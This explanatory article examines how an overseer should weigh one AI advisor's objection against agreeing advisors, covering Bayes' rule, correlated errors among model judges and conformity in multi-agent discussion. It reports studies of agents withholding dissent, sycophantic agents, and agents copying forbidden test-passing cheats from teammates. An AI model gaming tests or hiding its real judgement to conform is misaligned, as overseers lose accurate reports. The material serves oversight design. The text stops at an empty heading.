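# How to weigh one AI advisor's objection when the other advisors agree

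## The panel, the overseer and the probability terms needed

A panel of AI advisors is a set of AI systems that give one person, the overseer, their opinions on the same question. The overseer is responsible for the decision. A lone objection occurs when one advisor calls a proposal wrong or unsafe and all the others accept it. How much weight it deserves depends on how often such objections turn out to be right, how strong the argument behind this one is, and how bad a mistake would be.

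Suppose a company runs a payment system, and five AI advisors review each software change before release. One change makes the system retry a payment whenever the customer's bank takes too long to respond. Four advisors approve it. The fifth objects that a slow bank may already have taken the money, so the customer would pay twice. The overseer signs off releases and has no time to read every line of code. Four approvals seem like strong evidence that the change is safe, but four reviewers could easily miss a double charge.

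### Who uses panels

Many people put together a panel without calling it one. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe users who cannot check an answer themselves and so ask a second model, then a third, or put the same question to one model several times. In March 2026, Microsoft added a side-by-side mode called Model Council to the research tool in its Copilot assistant (Constellation Research, *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model*, 2026). It sends one question to OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude at the same time. According to Microsoft, the user gets both full reports plus a summary of where the models agree and where they diverge. Two models can disagree, but neither can outvote the other, so a panel needs at least three models before one can be the lone objector.

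Developers also use panels of models to grade the output of other models, an arrangement that goes by the name "LLM-as-a-judge".

Software review is the use closest to the payment example. In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool that sends several AI agents to inspect each proposed code change in parallel. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked like the kind that normally gets quick approval. The tool flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication (the check on who is logging in). The engineer fixed it and said they would not have caught it alone. The tool never approves changes itself, and approval remains "a human call".

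This tool is an imperfect example of a panel because, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem. If one agent finds a fault and the rest report nothing, their silence is only weak evidence against the fault, since they were looking for something else. In the payment example, all five advisors answer the same question, whether the change is safe to release, so the four approvals count as evidence against the fifth advisor's objection.

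### Three kinds of objection

An advisor can disagree with the rest about a matter of fact. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of several diagnostic systems reading the same medical scan, where one finds nothing concerning and another raises the possibility of cancer. There is a right answer, even if nobody can look it up at the time. With payment code, the advisors might disagree about whether the new code rounds amounts the same way as the old code, which a test could settle in minutes.

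A warning that an action is unsafe, such as the fifth advisor's objection, is harder to score because it combines a prediction (the customer may pay twice) with a judgement that the risk is too high to accept. Suppose the fault would appear only when a particular bank is slow on a particular day. The company could release the change, see no double charges for a year, and still have been wrong to release it. So the overseer has to define "faulty" in advance. In the payment example, a change is faulty if it contains an error the company would have wanted to fix before release, even if the error never costs anybody money.

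The third kind is a report that someone is doing something wrong. The advisor might state that the change sends a small share of refunds to an account belonging to the engineer who wrote it. Whether the code does this is a factual question, separate from whether the engineer intended it. A mistaken report harms a person rather than delaying a release. The people with the most to lose from the report may also decide what happens to it. One change can draw all three kinds of objection, and an overseer who treats them as the same kind will probably apply the wrong test to at least one.

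### How people react to a split panel

An overseer could look at the split and decide by intuition. Two sets of experiments give some idea of how well that works.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each system was right on 70% of the cases. When all five systems opposed a participant's first answer on reoffending, the participant switched 67% of the time. When only four opposed it, the participant switched 38% of the time. The switching rate fell from 65% to 42% for predictions about speed dates, while the drop for predictions about incomes was not statistically significant. One dissenting system can therefore make people much less likely to follow the majority. It is less clear that people resisted the majority in the right cases.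 Their accuracy still improved after advice on four-to-one splits in all three tasks. But on reoffending, participants who initially disagreed with the majority gave the right final answer 37% of the time when the panel split four to one, compared with 67% when it was unanimous. Part of that gap may reflect harder cases, because the systems tended to agree on easy ones.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested a simpler arrangement in which one AI model helped people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some of the 428 participants in the first experiment also saw a second opinion on every review. Those participants followed the model less both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. A second experiment gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to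 another AI model.

Disagreement makes people more cautious in general. To be cautious in the right cases, the overseer needs to estimate how much weight an objection from this advisor deserves.

### What one advisor's objection is worth

This example starts with just one of the five advisors. In it, 2% of the proposed changes are faulty. This is the base rate, meaning how often something is true in a defined class of cases before anyone considers the details of the present one. The advisor flags 80% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. A flag on a sound change is a false alarm.

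Out of 1,000 changes, the advisor then produces these results:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 flags, 16 point to a real fault, so a flag means a fault with a probability of about 25%. That share is the precision of the advisor's objections (in medicine, the positive predictive value). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer without the table:

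(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25

Three in four flags are false alarms, but a flag still raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 25%. An overseer will start to ignore the advisor if they remember only the false alarms, and will hold back many sound changes if they remember only that the advisor catches 80% of faults.

Mistaking the 80% for the answer is common. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 students of medicine and psychology a problem of the same form about a virus test. Even when the problem was given as counts of people, only 36% got it right, and the most common error was to give the share of infected people whom the test catches. Experienced doctors have done badly too. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex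 inference tasks* describes how Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 physicians what a positive screening test for bowel cancer means. All 24 had the same figures, but their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. The correct answer was about 5%. When another 24 physicians received the figures as counts, 16 got it right. A table of counts is therefore the safest tool for one advisor and one flag.

Odds are easier to work with than counts when there are several signals to combine. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the flag, the odds of a fault are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio of the flag is how many times more often it appears when the proposal is faulty than when it is sound, which is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Multiplying the two gives odds of 16 to 49 after the flag, which is again a probability of about 25%. The likelihood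 ratio of an approval is about 0.21, because the advisor passes 20% of faulty proposals and 95% of sound ones. An approval on its own therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 2% to about 0.4%.

Schulz and colleagues found some support for this division of labour. When the students had to work out what two positive tests in a row meant, about 11% succeeded with odds and 5% with counts. Both rates are low, so an overseer with several advisors should probably do the multiplication in a spreadsheet.

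Many formulas for combining opinions use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because this turns multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the payment change starts at −3.89 and the flag adds 2.77, giving −1.12. Zero means a probability of 50%, so the change is still more likely sound than faulty.

Unlike the likelihood ratio, precision depends on the base rate as well as on the advisor. If 10% of changes were faulty, the same advisor's flags would be right 64% of the time; at 0.2%, they would be right about 3% of the time. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* (2026) gives the example of a heart-trace test for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, that detects 79% of cases and gives a false alarm for 20.5% of healthy people. Its likelihood ratio is just under 4, so a positive result is a much weaker signal than the payment advisor's flag. But because 8.4% of the study population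 had the condition, the test's precision is 26%, almost the same as in the payment example.

A precision figure from one setting does not carry over to another. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect. The tool's precision may still be below 99%, because engineers may not bother to mark a finding they ignore. The figure also covers only the findings left after the tool discards doubtful ones, and it includes bugs of every severity. Minor bugs are common, and the tool finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines. The figure therefore does not give the chance that a particular objection to a payment change is right.

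Advisors can also attach a probability to an objection. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated advisor objects fifty times with 90% confidence each time, about 45 of the objections should prove right. Only a quarter of the payment advisor's flags are right, so it would be badly calibrated if it put 90% on every flag, but its flags would still be useful. If 2% of changes are faulty, an advisor that gave every change a 2% chance of being faulty would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help tell faulty changes from sound ones.

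### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting the four goes back to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It holds that if every voter has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. The theorem assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

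If five advisors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Keeping the advisors apart does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never speak to one another can still share the same misleading evidence. AI advisors also often share training data, so four approvals can carry much less information than four independent ones would.

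Requiring each advisor to be right more than half the time is also a weaker condition than it looks when faults are rare. In the payment example, an advisor that approved every change without reading it would be right 98% of the time. The advisor described above, which objects to 80% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones, is right only about 95% of the time but is clearly better. The encyclopedia entry discusses a stricter version of the theorem, in which each voter must beat a coin toss in every state of the world, which here means on faulty changes and on sound ones separately. The advisor that approves everything fails that test because it is wrong about every faulty change. Counting correct majorities also treats a needless delay and a double charge as equal errors, though they may cost very different amounts.

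Even when all the assumptions hold, disagreement is common. Five independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time will split four to one on about a third of all questions. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with twenty such advisors, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisors end up on each side 61% of the time. A lone objection is therefore no sign that the panel has broken down, but the split still affects how likely the majority is to be right. In another of their examples, the majority of fourteen advisors who are each right 70% of the time is correct in 94% of cases overall, but in only 85% of cases where the vote is eight to six. The theorem describes how often the majority is right over many questions, while the overseer is judging a single question and can see how the advisors voted.

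### The order of the overseer's task

The overseer first collects the opinions, and each advisor should answer before it sees what the others think. The overseer then estimates how likely a lone objection of this type is to be right, using the base rate and the advisors' past performance. This estimate should come before a close reading of the objection, because a vivid account of customers paying twice can easily make the overseer neglect the 2%. Next, the overseer judges whether the objection is soundly argued, whether a test could confirm it, and whether the advisor who raised it knows something the others do not. Finally, the overseer decides whether to release the change, hold it back or order a further check, based on the probability of a fault and the harm each kind of mistake would do.

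The last job is to keep records, which are needed for the next estimate. The 2%, 80% and 5% used here are assumptions, and a real company would have to get these figures from its own history. The company can calculate an advisor's precision by following up its objections. To learn what share of faulty changes the advisor catches, the company also has to trace later failures back to changes that the advisor approved.

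## Choosing the advisors and collecting their opinions separately

Suppose the payment company's fifth advisor reads the four approvals before writing its own opinion, and as a result drops half of its objections, mistaken and correct ones at the same rate. It now flags 40% of faulty changes and 2.5% of sound ones, instead of 80% and 5%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is still 16, so a flag is as strong evidence of a fault as before, but the overseer sees only half as many. An approval is now much weaker evidence that a change is sound, because it cuts the odds of a fault by 38% instead of 79%. The overseer can't detect this from the approval itself, which looks the same whether or not the advisor read the other opinions first.

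### Conformity in people

Psychologists have long studied this kind of yielding in people. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described experiments in which a student had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after hearing the rest of the group answer. The rest were actors, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Students almost never made a mistake when they did the task alone, but those in the group went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants were paid for correct answers. On political statements, 38% of answers conformed to the group's.

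When Asch had one actor give the right answer, conformity fell to about 5%. It still fell to 9% when that actor's answer was worse than the majority's. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one challenger makes it easier for others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. If advisors answer one after another, the result can therefore depend on whether the objector speaks first or last.

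People also conformed less when they wrote their answers down privately. In interviews afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had decided the group must be right. Others said they had known the correct answer but had not wanted to stand out. These people were withholding, which means giving the majority's answer in public and a different one in private.

### How much withholding a discussion can survive

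Discussion can correct a panel's wrong majority, but it also lets advisors influence one another. To prevent that influence, the overseer could forbid discussion and count the first answers. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when discussion corrects a wrong majority. In the model, there are two possible answers, one of them correct. In each round, every agent looks at the others' answers from the previous round and compares the majority's answer with its own private one.

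1. If the two differ, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. It then adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalisation rate.
2. Otherwise the agent states its own answer. It may then reconsider, with a probability of ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it.
3. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the correct answer with probability r.

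The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which reconsidering moves agents to the correct answer minus the rate at which it moves them away from it. It equals ρr − ρ(1 − r), or ρ(2r − 1).

The paper illustrates the model with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which makes γ 0.6. Suppose almost everyone in a huge team is wrong, only 100 agents are right, and c is 0.4. Forty of the 100 state the majority's answer, and 20 of those adopt it. The other 60 state the correct answer. They see only disagreement, so all of them reconsider, and 12 switch to the wrong answer. But their statements also make other agents reconsider and win over 48 of them. The correct minority grows from 100 to 116 (ignoring a one-round delay before the others react). If c is 0.7 instead, 35 agents adopt the wrong answer after stating it, 6 switch after stating the correct one, and only 24 others are won over. The minority shrinks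 to 83 and eventually dies out.

The minority holds steady when the gains from speaking up, (1 − c)γ, equal the losses from giving in, ca. Solving for c gives the critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

Below this rate, a discussion can overturn a wrong majority. If agents never internalise what they say, a is zero and c* is 1, so the team can recover at any withholding rate short of total silence. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, γ is zero or negative and even complete openness doesn't help. The formula assumes a very large team, so an overseer with five advisors shouldn't treat 0.55 as a safety limit. The balance the formula describes still applies when a lone objector is right.

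### Testing the model on hidden profiles

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on hidden profiles, a kind of problem that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The facts that all members of a group share favour the wrong choice. Each member also has facts that nobody else has, and only the full set shows which choice is right. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were split up. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

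In the version for language models, five agents running the same model form a hiring panel that must choose the candidate with more positive findings. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it counts four against three and picks the wrong person. In each task, zero to three of the five agents get enough private findings to answer correctly on their own.

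The agents first answer alone and then go through three rounds of discussion. In each round, an agent publishes a recommendation and can disclose one private finding. In a separate query, the agent gives a private answer after being told that nobody on the panel will see it. Studies of people have usually compared one group that answers in public with another that answers in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* argues that asking the same people both ways would probably be more sensitive, and this is easy to do with models.

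The researchers ran nine models, many of them small or cheap, such as gpt-4o-mini and gemini-3.8-flash, under three conditions. In one, they told the agents to answer honestly and added, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." In another, they told them that the team valued agreement and that their evaluation would depend partly on cohesion. In the third, they gave neither instruction.

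Withholding rose with the pressure to agree. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the smaller the advantage of discussion over a vote among the first answers. The pattern also held on HiddenBench (another set of hidden profiles) and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on questions that required combining several documents.

The researchers then set the withholding rate themselves for four of the models. When their software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished. When it published every private answer instead, only gpt-4o-mini improved. The other three models' public and private answers already matched, so there was no hidden dissent to reveal.

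Honesty instructions therefore have a limited effect. Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, but they stayed above their critical rate in all three conditions because their private answers also moved to the majority. Turning reasoning off, or down to the minimum, increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested. Reasoning models also tended to disclose findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right candidate. These results are not a reason to turn reasoning off for the first answers, since reasoning tends to help a model that works alone.

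The measured withholding rate probably overstates how much agents hide, because it counts every case where an agent drops its earlier private answer to join the majority, even if new evidence persuaded it. In most of these cases with reasoning models, the disclosed evidence and the agent's private answer by then both favoured the majority. The mathematical model also underestimates how often real teams recover from a wrong start, because it leaves out the evidence they share. Sharing evidence seems to help most, and an overseer can have the advisors do this without first showing them one another's votes.

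### Agents that yield but keep their first premise

A model's private answer may not reflect everything the model has computed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They asked questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to link the church to Spain and Spain to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

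As the model began its second answer, the researchers read its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which words the model is poised to produce. They checked how often Spain, the original middle step, was among the top 100 words and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country or city. They repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of the middle step, visible | Trace of the middle step, hidden |
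|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The trace columns cover only the cases where the model gave in. A trace of zero would mean the middle step appeared no more often than the unrelated one. When the first answer was hidden, all four models still represented the step that led to the right answer while stating the wrong answer.

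That doesn't show that the models believed the right answer. Ni and Zou pushed the models' internal activity towards the original middle step. In the two Qwen models, this brought back the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated step, though the researchers picked the best strength of push after seeing the results. The push had no effect in the other two models. When copies of a model debated freely, a vote based on their internal traces was also no more accurate than a vote on stated answers in the first round of discussion.

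An overseer usually can't inspect a commercial model's internals, but can record its answer before showing it the others' answers. The table also suggests keeping that answer visible to the advisor during the discussion. Hiding it made three of the four models give in more often, with the smaller Qwen model's rate rising from 8% to 89%. Llama gave in less often, and all four models are small, so this is worth testing on the actual advisors.

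### Cheating that spreads between agents

Advisors that see one another's work can also pick up bad methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

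In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could open a shared record that showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which no agent's work carried a label. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

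Claude Opus 5.5 was a large exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents were writing code rather than reviewing it. Still, payment advisors that run tests and share a log could plausibly copy a bad shortcut from one another, and they would then all approve because they had made the same mistake.

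Warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. An objection may therefore be more effective before the other advisors' approvals are on record.

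The overseer's request to the advisors should also avoid hinting at which answer will get the change approved. Telling agents who worked alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 cases to 30 of 68.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

When all five advisors approve, an overseer may consider ordering one of them to object. Research on groups of people gives some reason to want an objector. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that people facing a majority mostly compare their own position with the group's, but that they check the evidence to see who is right when a minority sticks consistently to its view.

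To test whether disagreement improves decisions, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Most of the groups faced a hidden profile. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of the groups found the best one. When the members disagreed but were all wrong, 26% did. When one member favoured the best candidate from the start, 62% did. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and brought up more of the facts. Even a mistaken objection can make a group think harder, though most groups whose members were all wrong still didn't find the best candidate. Each student had written down a preference before meeting the others, so there was a real disagreement to discuss.

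A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group, whatever they actually think. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants read the same arguments from a person who disagreed with them about how much compensation to award. Some learned that the person held that view, and others that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up their original opinion. In their own experiment, a sincere minority led to more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, whether the advocate's real opinion matched the assigned one, contradicted it or was unknown.

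*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result with 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for evidence that supported their favourite option. Still, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews which found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, though part of the benefit may come from the structure it gives a discussion.

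*RedDebate* (2025), a system in which language models debate to make their answers safer, includes a "devil" agent with instructions to disagree whether or not the other agents are right. Such an agent would object to every payment change, faulty or sound. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds of a fault stay at 1 to 49 after it objects. The overseer should never count its objection as a vote, but its arguments may still be useful if they point to something the overseer can check, such as a missing test for slow banks.

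It is less clear whether an assigned critic makes other models think again. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions about political and social issues, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each turn. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in more than 90% of comparisons in every group. The hostility seems to have changed the models' tone much more than their conclusions, though Qian could not measure accuracy because the questions had no right answers.

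Qian's models rarely changed their answers, while Ni and Zou's often gave in, perhaps because none of Qian's models faced three peers who all gave the same wrong answer to a factual question. Qian's result also suggests caution about Moscovici's point on consistency. If models usually keep their first answer through a discussion, an advisor adds little evidence by repeating its objection.

Models that agree too readily are also a problem. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that sycophantic agents make disagreement collapse and limit how well a debate works. More encouragingly, *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate for human teams making risk predictions and, under the right conditions, improved their decisions. Researchers don't yet seem to have repeated Nemeth's comparison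 with models, using identical arguments and changing only whether the objection was assigned. Until someone does, an assigned critic is best treated as a way to generate possible faults to check.

### Which models to put on the panel

A better way to get real disagreement is to choose advisors that don't all make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives an example from a medical exam. Four models from different developers, averaging 72% accuracy, answered a question correctly by three votes to one. A panel of OpenAI models averaging 81% accuracy got it wrong because almost all of them made the same error.

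That is a single question, and the overall advantage of variety was much smaller. Turkmen and colleagues compared several ways of picking a few models from a pool of 12. Picking the five most accurate gave an error rate of 17.0% on the medical questions. Their own method adds, at each step, the model that contributes the most new information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. It picked two OpenAI models, Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had an error rate of 16.3%. A third method put heavy weight on avoiding models that give similar answers, which brought in weak ones early. Its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%, worse than choosing on accuracy alone.

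They also show why adding more advisors eventually stops helping. Suppose every model is right 80% of the time, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.75, which was typical of models from the same developer in these tests. By their formula, even with an unlimited number of models and the best possible way of combining the answers, the combined answer would be wrong about 17% of the time. With a correlation of 0.45, typical of models from different developers, the minimum error rate would be about 10%.

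An overseer without hundreds of scored examples can't run the full method, but can approximate it by starting with the strongest model available and then favoring good models from other developers. The overseer shouldn't add a poor model just because it is different.

Advisors can also differ in the information and tools they are given. In the payment example, one advisor could get the bank's technical documentation, another the logs of past timeouts and a third the ability to run the code. All five should still answer the same question. The overseer needs to know what each advisor had, because one that never saw the timeout logs is less likely to spot a double charge.

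### A procedure for collecting opinions

For the payment panel, the evidence supports roughly this order of work:

1. Write one neutral question for all the advisors, including the definition of "faulty". Tell them that a correct objection is worth more than agreement, and say nothing about which answer the company hopes for.
2. Put the question to each advisor in a separate session, with no access to the others' answers or to a shared log. Note which documents and tools each one has.
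3. Record each advisor's verdict, its probability that the change is faulty, and its main reason. Four approvals with a 1% chance of a fault are very different from four approvals with a 20% chance, and a count of votes would hide this.
4. Save these answers where the discussion can't alter them. If all five approve with low probabilities and the change is minor, the overseer can stop here.
5. If the advisors disagree or hold different information, start a discussion. Share the evidence first, including whatever counts against each advisor's own view, and only then the verdicts. Leave each advisor's first answer in its view.
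6. After the discussion, ask each advisor for a public answer and, in a separate query, a private one. With one round of discussion, a panel of five needs 15 queries in total.
7. Keep both rounds and compare them. Suppose the fifth advisor withdraws its objection because the documentation shows that the bank rejects any payment request it has already processed. It has learned something, and the overseer can check the documentation. If it withdraws and cites only the other four approvals, the overseer should treat the original objection as still standing.

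## How often a lone objector is right

The overseer of the payment system now has five separate first answers, of which one is a flag and four are approvals. The chance that the flag is right depends heavily on how many independent opinions the four approvals represent.

### One flag against four approvals

The fifth advisor's flag raises the odds of a fault from 1 to 49 to 16 to 49. Each approval then multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If the four approving advisors err independently, the overseer can multiply by that figure four times:

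(1/49) × 16 × (0.20/0.95)⁴ ≈ 0.00064

Odds this small are almost equal to the probability, so the chance of a fault is about 0.06%. Out of a million changes, the fifth advisor would object alone about 39,900 times and be right in about 26 of those cases.

If the four are copies of one model and always give the same answer, three of the approvals add no information, so the overseer should multiply by 0.21 only once. The odds are then 0.069 and the probability is 6.4%, a hundred times higher than with four independent approvals.

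| Independent voices among the four approvals | Approvals multiply the odds by | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 0.044 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.06% |

Before anyone reviewed the change, the probability was 2%. With two voices, the approvals slightly outweigh the flag, so the probability ends up slightly below 2%. That is still much worse than with a unanimous panel. If the fifth advisor had approved too, the probability with two voices would be about 0.02%.

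Every row of the table is based on the objector being independent of the other four advisors, so that it catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound changes even among changes the others have approved. The 80% may be too high, because a fault that four reviewers miss is probably subtle, and the fifth is more likely to miss it too. If the fifth advisor catches only 40% of such faults, with the same rate of false alarms, the top figure in the table falls from 6.4% to 3.3%. But an advisor that has the bank's technical documentation could do better than 80% on the faults that the others miss.

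### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent votes a real panel provides by giving 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven model families. For each pair, the models decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

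Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same pairs. The average, written φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the effective number of votes, which is how many fully independent advisors would carry the same information as the actual panel of n:

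n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine judges would count as nine votes if φ were 0 and as one if it were 1. As the number of judges grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth less than 2.6 votes, and five are already worth 1.96.

Panels of four drawn from the nine had 1.85 effective votes on average. Using that as the number of independent approvals in the payment calculation gives a fault probability of about 1.8%. This is rough, because the formula for effective votes was designed to measure the precision of an average, not to multiply likelihood ratios. Still, it suggests that four approvals are usually worth much closer to two independent approvals than to four.

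The result held up well when Kohli changed the set-up. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' answers more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On three other tasks it ranged from 1.99 to 2.48. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports a similarly low number for questions with no single right answer.

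Choosing judges from different developers did not make them independent. The two most closely correlated judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent votes fell to 1.93, apparently because the best judges all failed on the same hard pairs. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes.

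Some of the correlation comes from pairs that are hard for everybody. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and simulated judges who erred independently within each group. The majority of the simulated judges was right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right 72% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap (13.5% with ten groups instead of three). Even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

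### The majority's record, split by split

An appendix to Kohli's study groups the sentence pairs by entropy, a measure of how divided the votes were. An entropy of 0.349 can only come from an eight-to-one vote, and the other common two-way splits can be identified the same way.

| Votes | Pairs | Majority right | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | Almost 100% |
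| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had erred independently. When one judge disagreed with the other eight, the majority was wrong in 38 of 178 cases (21%). The lone judge was right in at most 38 of those cases, because there were three labels and both sides could be wrong. So at least 79% of lone objectors were wrong, compared with about 99.9% expected if errors had been independent.

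In the table, a single dissenting vote multiplied the odds that the majority was wrong by only 2.7, from 0.10 when all nine judges agreed to 0.27 when one did not. In the payment example, replacing the fifth advisor's approval with a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 76. The dissent mattered less in the table because Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so a dissenting vote was often a mistake, while the payment advisor rarely flags a sound change. A company whose advisors flag sound changes much more than 5% of the time should expect a multiplier closer to 2.7.

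The 21% may not hold for other panels. Two-thirds of the sentence pairs came from the groups on which people disagreed moderately or strongly, and some have no clearly right answer. All nine judges missed the human majority's label on 51 pairs. Of these, 36 were in the group with the most human disagreement, and on average about 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. The majority of judges was also wrong on 28% of all pairs, whereas only 2% of payment changes are faulty. Kohli adds that errors may be correlated differently in code review. The judges were also older than the strongest models of late 2026.

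### Faults that every advisor misses

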